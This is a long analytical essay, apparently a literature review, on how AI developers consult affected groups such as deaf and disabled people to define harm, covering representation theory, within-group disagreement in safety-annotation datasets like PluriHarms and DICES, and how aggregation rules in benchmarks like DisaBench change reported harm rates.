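Saward says that audiences can "read back" a claim, in effect asking the maker, "Who are you to tell me what I want?" In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration. Voters were both the people he was describing and his audience, and the result suggested that many of them did not accept the description. Deaf people have no chance to challenge the developer's claim if it is made only to hospitals, whose managers have little reason to dispute it.

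Saward recognises that claims can silence the people they describe, and in *What's going on in representation* recommends asking what those people think of a claim and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims. To do this, a developer could publish its draft definition of harm in sign language as well as in writing, name the people it consulted, and answer objections before release. Anyone it invites to help define harm could ask for this as a condition of taking part, so that other members could correct their account.

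But acceptance doesn't prove that a claim is fair. People may accept a description of themselves because it flatters them or because they have never seen another. Saward describes his approach as more interpretive than normative, so it is better at explaining how someone comes to represent a group than at judging whether they should. Salkin's work is more useful for judging, because she lists complaints that the people represented can legitimately make, including that a representative misdescribed them, failed to consult them, or conceded something on their behalf.

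### When a description becomes an identity

A definition of harm may also affect how a group's members see themselves and one another. Mansbridge considers this the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by likeness, which encourages essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share some essential nature. That belief tends to hide minorities within the group. She notes that feminist organisations that appealed to "sisterhood" mostly described the concerns of white middle-class women.

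*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) applies this worry to AI models. Researchers often try to make a model portray a group more accurately by collecting members' views and training the model to match them. But members dispute who belongs to the group and what it values, and both change over time, so somebody has to choose which account the model should match. Drawing on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, Engelmann and Susser warn that training models this way may encourage people to conform to the powerful members' account of the group, even if they don't recognise themselves in it.

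Suppose the developer consults a deaf association whose leaders all sign, and the leaders persuade the developer to treat any favourable talk about implants as harmful. A deaf teenager then asks the chatbot whether she should get an implant, and it answers with a paragraph about the value of deaf culture. She may conclude that real deaf people don't want what she wants. If the leaders had told her the same thing themselves, she could have argued with them or asked someone else's parents. A widely used chatbot would give the leaders' view to thousands of teenagers who have never heard of the association.

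Fraser judges such claims by "parity of participation", the standard that social arrangements should let all adults deal with one another as peers. A group that asks for recognition has to show that prevailing attitudes or institutions deny its members this equal standing. The remedy must not lower anyone else's standing, inside the group or outside it. White supremacists who feel demeaned by living among other races fail this test, and so does a religious minority that wants recognition for practices that subordinate its women.

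On this view, someone who helps define harm should explain how an output lowers people's standing, not just show that it is inaccurate. An accurate output can also do harm. Engelmann and Susser mention older image searches that returned mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse". The results roughly matched the American workforce, but arguably reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job.

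Fraser's standard gives the developer a reason to refuse some requests from a group's leaders, even popular ones, but an annotator can't work out from it how to label a particular answer. Fraser denied that any algorithm could calculate parity, and Engelmann and Susser leave the question to public debate, which is of limited help to a company about to release a model. Their paper is also purely philosophical. They give good reasons to expect pressure to conform, but no evidence of how often people change their behaviour because of how an AI model portrays their group.

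Refusing to consult people for fear of stereotyping them also has a drawback. The introduction to *Reevaluating the Contingent "Yes"*, a set of essays on Mansbridge's article, describes the same problem in the study of women in politics, where avoiding generalisations about women can reinforce male dominance. Mansbridge justifies a group's place by its history, which doesn't require claiming that its members are all alike. She asks whether the group has fewer representatives than chance would predict, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately stopped them from doing so. If the answer to all three is yes, the group has a good case for special measures, at least until the barriers disappear.

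### How far one witness goes

Instead of deference, Táíwò favours what residents did in Flint, Michigan, after the city began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014. Within about a month, they reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. One bad tap was enough to show that something was wrong somewhere, but not how much lead was in the city's water. The state's environment department insisted that the water was safe, and later produced a report that met the federal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. The residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave sample kits to their neighbours, and showed that the report was fraudulent. Táíwò writes that they needed the lead out of their water, not someone to understand what it felt like to be poisoned.

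A small workshop can do what those first complaints did. If a developer treats twelve participants as witnesses, it matters much less that they are unusual, because an unusual person can notice a real harm, as Moseley-Braun did, though she was a very unusual senator. The distinction between witnesses and delegates therefore answers much of the criticism that small consultations are unrepresentative, as long as developers use the consultations to find harms worth testing for or researching further.

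One person's injury proves that a harm exists, but the lack of injury among twelve people is weak evidence that it doesn't, because a workshop of twelve can easily miss everyone whom an AI's answer harms. If the answer harms one deaf person in twenty, even a randomly selected workshop of twelve deaf people has a 54% chance of including no one it harms. A company therefore learns very little when the few members of a group it consults report no harm.

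Some witnesses also stay silent. Townsend and Lupin cite research by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw on African Americans who were reluctant to discuss domestic violence because they feared listeners would take it as proof of stereotypes about Black men. Others speak, but people don't believe them. Alcoff (2021), in *'To Possess the Power to Speak'*, argues that survivors of sexual violence who speak publicly face injustice in how others treat their knowledge. A developer may likewise find a calm professional more credible than an angry teenager, and so favour the advantaged members Táíwò discusses.

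The distinction fails altogether when sincere witnesses disagree. Suppose a second deaf woman is happy with her implant and finds it patronising when a chatbot avoids the subject. If one sincere complaint is enough to make an answer harmful, then praising implants and avoiding the subject are both harmful, and the chatbot can say almost nothing about them. In a community of 10,000 people, nearly any sentence will hurt somebody. But if the developer requires fifty complaints before it acts, it will overlook a harm that affects only thirty people, however severe it is. Under either rule, the developer is judging whose experience counts, and it can't settle that question from the testimony.

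How much this matters depends on what the developer does next. If one deaf woman suggests a test about deafness, adding it to a benchmark carries little risk, particularly if the benchmark reports the result separately. But blocking an answer for every user because she objects to it could deprive other deaf people of information they want.

Asking the two women for their reasons may also help. The first objects to the word "defect", and the second wants useful facts about implants, so both might accept an answer that explains what implants do without calling deafness a defect. If they still disagree, the developer needs to find out how many deaf people agree with each woman and how badly each answer affects them, or find someone whom deaf people have authorised to decide.

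## How much do people in the same group disagree about harm?

To find out how many deaf people agree with each of the two women, the developer would have to show several hundred deaf people the same answers and record what each person thinks. Researchers have run studies like this with broader groups, such as women, Black Americans and people in India. If a group's members mostly agree about harm, it makes little difference which twelve of them a company invites to a workshop. If they disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with everybody else, the company will learn what those twelve people think but not much about the rest of the group.

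### A ten-point gap

Suppose researchers ask city dwellers and country dwellers to rate how harmful a chatbot's answer is, from 0 to 100. City dwellers give it 60 on average and country dwellers 50. Within each group, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 25 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about a third of city dwellers give ratings more than 25 points from their group's average.

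Statisticians divide up such disagreement using the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each group's mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 55, so the difference between the groups contributes 5² = 25. The spread within the groups contributes 25² = 625. Group membership therefore explains 25 out of 650, or about 4% of the variance. The other 96% is disagreement among people in the same group.

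If we pick one person at random from each group, the city dweller's rating will be ten points higher on average, but the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of about 35 points (25 × √2). The city dweller will give the lower rating about 39% of the time, despite belonging to the stricter group.

The gap between the groups is still real, because chance would almost never produce it with 200 people in each group. A newspaper could truthfully report that city dwellers find the answer 20% more harmful. But if a company consulted twelve city dwellers chosen at random, their average would typically differ from the average for all city dwellers by about seven points (25/√12), which is most of the gap between the groups.

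### PluriHarms

PluriHarms, a benchmark released in January 2026, is close to this example because 100 people rated the same 150 items from 0 to 100. The items were requests to a chatbot, not the chatbot's answers. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They then chose 150, mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked 100. One request that divided people asked which objects academic studies most often record in self-harm incidents.

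The researchers also asked the annotators about their backgrounds, values and personalities. People who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more, tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. All these traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance in the ratings. When the researchers let the effect of one trait depend on another, so that education could matter more for some personalities than for others, the figure rose to 6.9%. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

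The figures for traits look small partly because the total variation includes the 27% that comes from some requests being worse than others. Without that 27%, traits explain about 3% of the remaining variation, or 9% in combination. Some of that 9% is probably chance, since 100 people are too few to test two dozen predictors reliably. The researchers asked about much more than age, race and gender, but the traits they recorded still left most of the disagreement unexplained.

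A person's ratings of other requests predicted their judgments better than everyone's average ratings did. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 100 of one annotator's ratings and had it predict that annotator's other 50. Its predictions were wrong by 19.6 points on average. When they gave it the average of everyone's ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 points with no ratings at all. Using the annotator's own ratings instead of the average therefore cut the error by 23%. Part of the gain may come from learning how an annotator uses the scale, for instance that she never goes above 70. An error of almost 20 points after 100 examples is still large.

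All the annotators lived in the United States and rated requests in English, so PluriHarms can't show how people disagree elsewhere. Its requests were also chosen to be contentious, and people would presumably agree more about the ordinary requests that make up most of a chatbot's traffic.

### Men and women rating the same answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. The model had no safety filters, so some answers were quite nasty. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings for emotional awareness were 44% higher from Black participants than from White participants, and 27% higher from conservatives than from liberals.

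These percentages are easy to misread because the researchers used a kind of regression whose results normally describe odds. If the 18% is a difference in odds, then when a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer at or above a certain level of toxicity, a comparable man has a 45% chance. By that calculation, gender explains less than 1% of the variation in toxicity ratings, a smaller share than in the example of city and country dwellers.

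People within each group agreed only moderately. On the usual scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement on toxicity was 0.38 both among women and among men. The other groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. Ali and colleagues also report that ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, but this includes small differences, such as a 2 from one person and a 3 from another. Three people choosing at random from five options would differ 96% of the time.

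Small average differences can still affect a product. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers 3.4 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's.

### DICES, PRISM and their successors

Until a few years ago, researchers could hardly measure disagreement within groups, because a typical dataset had three to five raters for each item, too few to show how much women, for example, disagree with each other. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) changed this by having 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. It also includes a second set of 990 conversations, rated by people in the United States and India. In the smaller set, the majority of raters disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations, and the experts were nearly always stricter.

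*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used the 350 conversations to compare how much people agree with their own group and with everyone else, measuring both on the same scale.

| Raters in DICES | Agreement with one another | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 |
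| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |

Women agreed with one another slightly less than they agreed with men, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The nine Asian women agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, so a company that consulted one of them would have learned very little about the other eight women's views. With so few raters, however, one or two unusual ones could have produced this result. White men agreed more with one another than with other people, largely because they rated most conversations safe.

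Group membership matters more in some datasets than in others. *GRASP* also covers a dataset of offensive social media comments with about 4,300 raters in 21 countries. Raters from sub-Saharan Africa agreed with one another 36% more than with everyone else, but both levels of agreement were low (0.142 and 0.104). *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics had little connection with safety ratings in DICES, but that demographics, especially age, had a strong connection with ratings in a larger dataset of toxic comments. Overall agreement was low in both datasets.

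*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. In a sample matched to the American population, no model was the first choice of more than 45% of people. But participants chose their own topics, so when two people gave different ratings, they were usually rating different answers. PRISM is therefore better evidence of how varied people's preferences are than of how much two people disagree about the same thing.

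*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extended the DICES approach to AI-generated pictures. Women agreed with one another only 4% more than with other raters, and members of Generation Z only 3% more, but young Black raters agreed with one another 38% more. A narrow group can therefore share a view that doesn't show up when its members are counted only as part of a broader group. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data for experiments on adapting models to individual users.

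Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) make the broadest comparison in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched more than a thousand papers for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from, and found eight, including PRISM and the larger DICES set. Some raters are stricter than others, giving higher harm ratings whatever the item, and the researchers measured how much of this difference demographics and cultural region explained. Demographics (age, gender and ethnicity) explained about 5% on average, and so did region. For PRISM, the figures were 2.7% and 1.4% respectively. Together, demographics and region explained about 10% on average, so roughly 90% of the differences in strictness were between people whom the datasets describe in the same way.

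### Why people give different ratings

Two people can rate the same answer differently because they have different values, but also for other reasons. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for these other reasons in DICES. They fitted simple rules, such as "unsafe if the user says something false and the model changes the subject", to each rater's labels and compared these rules with those fitted to the experts' labels.

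Some raters apparently misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, but they marked conversations as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. Others seem to have interpreted an unclear instruction differently from one another. Some thought changing the subject after a hateful remark was safe, while others thought it left the remark unchallenged. Both readings are reasonable. A clearer instruction would have removed the disagreement, but whoever wrote it would have had to decide which side was right.

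The wording of a question can have the same effect. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators rated AI-generated pictures separately for harm to themselves and harm to others. The two scores differed, more so for men than for women. If a survey asks only "Is this harmful?", a man who isn't bothered by a picture may say no even if he thinks it would hurt someone else.

Differences in experience also lead to disagreement. In PluriHarms, people who had encountered more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, perhaps because they could more easily imagine what a request might lead to. Experience probably matters most when the text is about the rater's own group. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that group effects are strongest in such cases, for example when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. This is a good reason not to apply the figures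 for women or Black Americans in general to deaf people judging remarks about deafness, who might agree with each other much more.

Disagreements about values are harder to isolate. In one DICES conversation, a user insisted that the earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. The two groups may disagree about whether a chatbot should correct people, but they may also have interpreted "unsafe" in the instructions differently. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear instructions and differing values are often hard to tell apart, and they don't claim that belonging to a generation or other group causes people's views on safety.

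*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark covering several cultures and languages, tries to reduce the confusion by asking annotators two separate questions. The first is whether an answer encourages or enables material harm, illegal acts or physical danger, given the laws and customs of a particular place. The second is whether the answer is culturally appropriate. Annotators can therefore object to a rude answer without calling it unsafe. But they now have to say what counts as harm where they live, so their judgments are partly estimates for their whole community.

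### Could most of it be noise?

If people in the same group disagree mainly because they are tired, careless or confused, their disagreement shows little about their views, and a company could reasonably average it out. Some evidence supports this explanation. Aroyo and colleagues had to discard the work of 19 of their 123 raters, some of whom had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. They say researchers still need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from errors.

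The best test is to ask people to rate the same items again some weeks later. When the Kenyan project lead rated some pictures twice, agreement between the two rounds was only 0.54. That was one person and a different task, but it suggests that expecting perfect agreement, a score of 1, is unrealistic. If the same person's ratings agree at only about 0.5 or 0.6, the 0.38 among women in the study by Ali and colleagues is more agreement than it seems.

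Noise can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. In the example of city and country dwellers, if half of the variance within each group came from carelessness, removing it would raise the share that group membership explains from 4% to about 7%. Group membership would explain half of the remaining variance only if 96% of the variance within the groups were noise.

Random errors also don't repeat, so knowing someone's past errors wouldn't help predict her next rating. But past ratings did help in PluriHarms. *Beyond Demographics* reports the same for five other datasets, including DICES. The researchers trained a language model to predict individual annotators' ratings. Giving it an annotator's age, gender, race and education helped a little. Giving it only an anonymous number for each annotator, so that it could learn that person's habits, helped much more. For annotators who weren't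 in the training data, demographic details made almost no difference.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of toxic comments, similarly found that adding demographic information did not significantly improve predictions of individuals' labels. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Much of the disagreement within groups therefore seems to be stable and personal. It could reflect beliefs or merely habits, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, and these studies can't fully separate the two.

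### Small averages, large exceptions

Averaging over many items can also hide large disagreements about a few of them. Suppose that two groups rate 100 answers. Their average ratings match on 90, and the same group is stricter by 50 points on each of the other ten. The average gap is five points. If the standard deviation within each group is again 25, group membership explains less than 1% of the variance overall, but half the variance on the ten disputed answers. On those ten, a random member of the stricter group gives a lower rating than a random member of the other group only 8% of the time. If each group were the stricter one on five of the ten, the average gap would be zero.

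Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters' countries into four quadrants by whether people there tend to hold traditional or secular values and whether they prioritize survival or self-expression. They flagged an item if, more likely than not, a majority in exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this test. One was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from a more traditional quadrant found it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did, so a company that asked only those eight would have labelled it harmless.

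In the larger DICES set, 130 of the 990 conversations were flagged. In 107 of these, only raters in the traditional, survival-minded quadrant, presumably the Indian raters, saw a problem. Averaging the ratings had hidden many conversations that American raters alone would have judged acceptable.

The 10% figure is probably too high, however, because the method accepts as few as three raters from a quadrant. If an item divided everyone evenly, with no cultural difference, and three people from each of two quadrants rated it, the method would flag it by chance about 22% of the time. Few items divide people so evenly, so chance probably doesn't explain all the flags, but it must explain some. The researchers also applied a stricter threshold, which would flag the same hypothetical item only 3% of the time. The overall rate then fell to about 3% of items, which is still a lot for a chatbot with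 millions of users.

These results limit what we can conclude from the small differences between groups found elsewhere. The 2.3% in PluriHarms doesn't show that a company can ignore who its annotators are. In the same study, Li and colleagues found that politics, race and sexual orientation had small effects on how much weight people gave to harm to children. The averages do show that a person's group is a poor guide to their opinion of an answer when nothing else is known about the answer or the person.

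A developer would like to predict which answers will divide people so that it can ask more people about those answers. Saakyan and colleagues trained language models to identify culturally sensitive items, and the better one scored 0.72 on a measure where flagging every item would score about 0.67. Models also couldn't reliably predict how raters from each quadrant would judge an item. So if the developer wants to know whether an answer about cochlear implants divides deaf people who sign from those who use implants, it will have to show the answer to a fair number of people from both groups.

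## How do conflicting judgements of harm become a single label?

A developer that shows a model's answer about cochlear implants to several hundred deaf people will probably get conflicting judgements. Most evaluations turn these into one label, harmful or safe, because a benchmark needs a score and a filter has to either block an answer or let it through. A developer can therefore consult people widely and carefully and still produce a dataset that doesn't record their disagreement.

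### Turning words into data

Some disagreement is lost before labelling begins. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 "participation brokers", the researchers, practitioners and activists who bring people into machine-learning projects and turn what they say into something engineers can use. One broker spoke of getting participants to "express their concerns and needs correctly", which in practice meant expressing them as data a machine could process. Participants wanted to talk about their problems and grew frustrated when the conversation narrowed to the format a classifier needed.

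A man with a stammer might say that a remark is fine from his speech therapist but insulting from his bank's chatbot. If the spreadsheet has a column for "harmful" but none for who is speaking, the broker has to record his answer as a single yes or no.

Such requirements are sometimes reasonable. In one project, participants had to record objects in different places and different light because the system wouldn't have worked otherwise. Some brokers ran tutorials to explain these needs so that participants could influence how the project collected data. In some projects in the Global South, participants helped decide whether a model was good enough to use. But Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the brokers kept the power to decide which categories existed and which labels were correct. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed no participants, and few of the brokers worked in industry or government.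 They also looked for projects known for good collaboration, so participants in ordinary projects probably have even less control.

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops to ask ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala how AI-generated pictures should show objects such as a guide cane or a racing boat. They turned the answers into checklists and left out any criterion that participants strongly disagreed about. For example, blind participants disagreed about whether a picture of a cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the checklist doesn't mention tape.

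Leaving the tape out of the criteria gave one side what it wanted, because a picture of a cane with red tape could then pass. A picture had to meet every criterion on the list to count as appropriate, so failing any one of the agreed criteria was enough to reject it. A disputed criterion had no effect on the label, however much it mattered to the people who raised it.

Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop pictures, but every final label is a 1 or a 0. The labels matched the majority's view for more than 80% of the pictures, although Johnson and colleagues point out that they had built the checklists from the same judgements. They call their choice value-laden and warn that it could reproduce the dominant view within a community.

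### How DisaBench was made

DisaBench, the disability benchmark that recruited people through an employee network, shows what happens at the labelling stage. Microsoft built it to test how language models treat disabled people, including when users aren't trying to provoke harmful responses. For instance, a chatbot might tell a blind person who wants to fry an egg to touch the hot pan.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people. In five further working sessions, disabled contributors and red-teaming practitioners settled on twelve categories of harm. A category stayed only if the people it would affect recognised it as meaningful, which in effect gave the contributors a veto. Someone also had to have observed the harm in the models' answers, so it could be dropped even if it mattered to the contributors.

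This gave disabled people more influence than most of the consultations that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. But the veto applied to the list of categories, and a much smaller group judged the answers. The team wrote 175 prompts and put them to three models (Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4), which produced 525 answers. Four annotators with lived experience of disability shared the labelling, with two judging each answer harmful or safe. When the two disagreed, the decision went to a fifth rater, who had expertise in red teaming but no lived experience of disability. All three of the paper's authors were among the raters.

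Kim and colleagues kept no data on individual workshop participants. This protects employees who talked about their disabilities, but it also means nobody can find out how many of them recognised a particular harm.

### What kappa measures

Two annotators who tossed coins would agree about half the time, so the percentage of answers they agree on is a poor measure of how alike they think. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for chance:

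κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. As with the earlier agreement scores, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

In DisaBench, the two annotators agreed on 382 of the 525 answers, or 72.8%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because they called most answers safe. The paper's totals imply that 26.4% of all labels were "harmful". Two people who labelled at random at that rate would agree 61.1% of the time (0.264² + 0.736²), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly (0.728 − 0.611) / (1 − 0.611), or 0.30. Kim and colleagues report an average of 0.31, with pairs of annotators ranging from 0.10 to 0.72.

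Pairs of raters with similar percentage agreement can have quite different kappas. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of software that searches engineering drawings, one pair agreed on 76.7% of items and had a kappa of 0.51. Another pair agreed on 77.2% but had a kappa of only 0.36, because chance alone would have produced more of their agreement.

DisaBench's annotators agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. They agreed least about pity, which includes glorifying disabled people (κ = 0.09), and erasure, which means ignoring a disability when it is relevant (κ = 0.18). Yet they had rated the prompts about erasure among the most harmful in the benchmark, at an average of 4.55 out of 5. People can therefore agree that a kind of harm is serious but disagree about which answers contain it.

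The two kappas are based on only 33 answers about pity and 30 about erasure. If annotators call a fifth of the answers harmful, agreeing on two more of the 33 would raise kappa by nearly 0.2. Both kappas are low, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.18 therefore means very little.

Kim and colleagues think that disabled people dispute what counts as pity or erasure. They argue that the guidelines weren't too vague, because the same guidelines produced good agreement about physical harm. This is plausible but not conclusive, since the guidelines could have been clear about physical harm but still vague about pity. The annotators may also have known different things. Someone with dyslexia might miss a problem that a blind colleague notices, and then it would make sense to trust the blind colleague. Outsiders can't check these explanations, because Kim and colleagues are withholding the annotations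 to protect the annotators' privacy.

### Three harm rates from the same labels

The share of harmful answers in DisaBench depends heavily on what happens to the 143 answers (27.2%) that divided the two annotators.

| Rule for calling an answer harmful | Harmful answers | Share of all 525 |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must call it harmful | 67 | 12.8% |
| The fifth rater settles disagreements | 124 | 23.6% |
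| One annotator is enough | 210 | 40.0% |

Kim and colleagues report the middle figure. The other two are calculations from their totals. Both annotators called 67 answers harmful, and the fifth rater added 57 of the 143 disputed ones. (The paper also gives a rate of 17.5%, which is 67 out of the 382 answers that the annotators agreed on. It leaves the disputed answers out instead of counting them as safe.)

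Changing the rule can therefore triple the harm rate even when the models' answers and the annotators' opinions stay the same. Requiring both annotators to agree that an answer is harmful guards against one careless person. Accepting one annotator's judgement makes sense if missing a harm would be much worse than raising a false alarm. Calling in a third rater when the first two disagree amounts to a majority vote in which the third rater decides the label.

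In 86 of the disputed cases, the fifth rater sided with the annotator who had called the answer safe, overruling a disabled annotator who had found it harmful. Kim and colleagues observe that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The fifth rater didn't know who had given which label, which prevented favouritism but made it impossible to give extra weight to a blind annotator's view of an answer about blindness.

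The paper calculates harm rates in two ways, either leaving out disputed answers or including them as the fifth rater settled them. Llama has the highest harm rate either way, followed by Grok and then Phi, but other results depend on the method. With disputed answers left out, prompts about vision produced harm about three times as often as prompts about neurodiversity and learning (38% against 13%), but only about twice as often with them included (37% against 17.5%). If a company refused to release any model with a harm rate above 20%, Grok would pass with disputed answers left out (17.1%) and fail with them included (22.9%).

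Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations, including the use of a single adjudicator, and recommend using several in future. They say that four annotators can't represent the full range of disability, that some results are based on small numbers, and that the team lacked direct experience of being deaf or hard of hearing. They also acknowledge that working for a company that builds AI may have led them, consciously or not, to focus on harms the company could fix.

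The benchmark does identify harms that ordinary safety tools miss. Two automatic filters caught only 1% and 2% of the answers that its disabled annotators had labelled harmful. Kim and colleagues also kept separate ratings of each prompt's severity for urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person. These ratings can differ, since dangerous cooking advice may break no law and an argument against letting blind people vote may cause no physical injury. Kim and colleagues could have kept the conflicting labels separate in the same way.

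### Majority votes and casting votes

DisaBench's procedure is fairly ordinary. At one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, three workers labelled each item and the majority decided. A senior researcher settled the 152 of 3,600 items that all three labelled differently. At earlier stages, two annotators first tried to resolve their disagreements by discussing them.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation published from 2020 to 2025. They describe majority voting as the standard practice and argue that it silences minorities in subjective tasks such as judging toxicity. They also found pressure towards agreement before votes are counted. Researchers have a reason to remove annotators who differ from the rest, because high agreement scores look like high quality. Paid annotators, particularly in poorer countries, may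 give the answers they think the client wants because they fear losing their pay. The review doesn't measure how often a majority vote changes a benchmark's results.

Suppose 30% of disabled people would find an answer harmful, and a company picks its annotators at random from all disabled people. The majority will call the answer harmful 22% of the time with three annotators, but only 8% of the time with eleven. Hiring more annotators usually improves a dataset, but under majority rule it makes the label less likely to reflect the judgement of the 30%.

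A majority vote works well when a question has a right answer. If a chatbot tells a blind man to touch a hot pan, and 70% of annotators notice while 30% aren't paying attention, adding more annotators makes the majority more likely to be right. But a majority vote treats all disagreement alike, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that different causes of disagreement need different responses. Annotators who misunderstood the task need better training, and an unclear rule needs rewriting. If annotators hold different values, someone has to think about how to accommodate them.

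Giving the decision to an expert doesn't necessarily help. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that experts who judged the safety of mental health chatbots disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging can't resolve the disagreement. A company that appoints one of these experts to settle disagreements is also choosing that expert's philosophy, perhaps without knowing it.

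### Recording how many people object, and who

Suppose a chatbot tells a wheelchair user that she is an inspiration for going to work every day, and 100 wheelchair users judge whether the answer is harmful. Eighteen of the 25 who have used a wheelchair since childhood say it is, as do 12 of the other 75. Under majority rule, the answer is labelled safe because 70 of the 100 don't find it harmful.

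One alternative is to record the distribution of labels, here 30% harmful and 70% safe. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. The same 30% could be spread evenly among wheelchair users or, as here, concentrated among those who have used a wheelchair longest.

Distributions also need many more annotators. With two labels for each answer, as in DisaBench, the only possible results are 0%, 50% and 100%. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many raters each item needs for reliable statistical comparisons. On one measure, accounting for raters' habits across items raised the best number from 40 to 100 for the DICES conversations and from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxic comments. With 100 raters for each answer, DisaBench would have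 needed 52,500 judgements instead of 1,050 plus the fifth rater's.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests saving money by assigning extra annotators only to items likely to divide people. But it also found that models often underestimated disagreement on items where people took opposite sides, so this approach could leave the items that most need extra annotators without them.

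Another option is to report scores by group. In the example, these would be 72% for people who have used a wheelchair since childhood and 16% for everyone else. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe even though the overall majority had labelled them safe. The researchers suggest adding rules that describe underrepresented groups' judgements to the majority's rules, so that a filter would also catch what these groups consider unsafe.

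This would protect minorities, but it would also let each group limit what everybody else can read. If ten groups each objected to a different 3% of answers, the filter would block 30%. Each group would also set its rules by majority vote, so the seven people in the example who have used wheelchairs since childhood and don't mind the compliment would be outvoted within their own group.

### Choosing a jury

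Gordon and colleagues propose letting developers choose whose judgements count. Their software learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A developer chooses the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men, and the software predicts the jury's verdict. It repeats this for 100 juries with the same make-up and takes the median verdict.

To test the idea, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments, and analysed the juries of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly the more divisive ones. The comparison changed both the software and the juries, so some of that 14% may come from the software.

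In the wheelchair example, a jury with six members from each group would cast about 5.3 of its twelve votes for "harmful" on average, so it would usually allow the compliment. With eight seats for people who have used a wheelchair since childhood, the average would be 6.4 votes, which is just enough to block it. Whoever assigns the seats can decide the outcome without changing anyone's opinion.

Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could leave out a relevant group or even choose racists as jurors, and they want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it. This improves on a majority vote, where the jury is whoever happened to label the data. But the jurors never see the new comments. A model predicts what they would say, and in difficult cases that is no substitute for asking them.

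### Letting people explain

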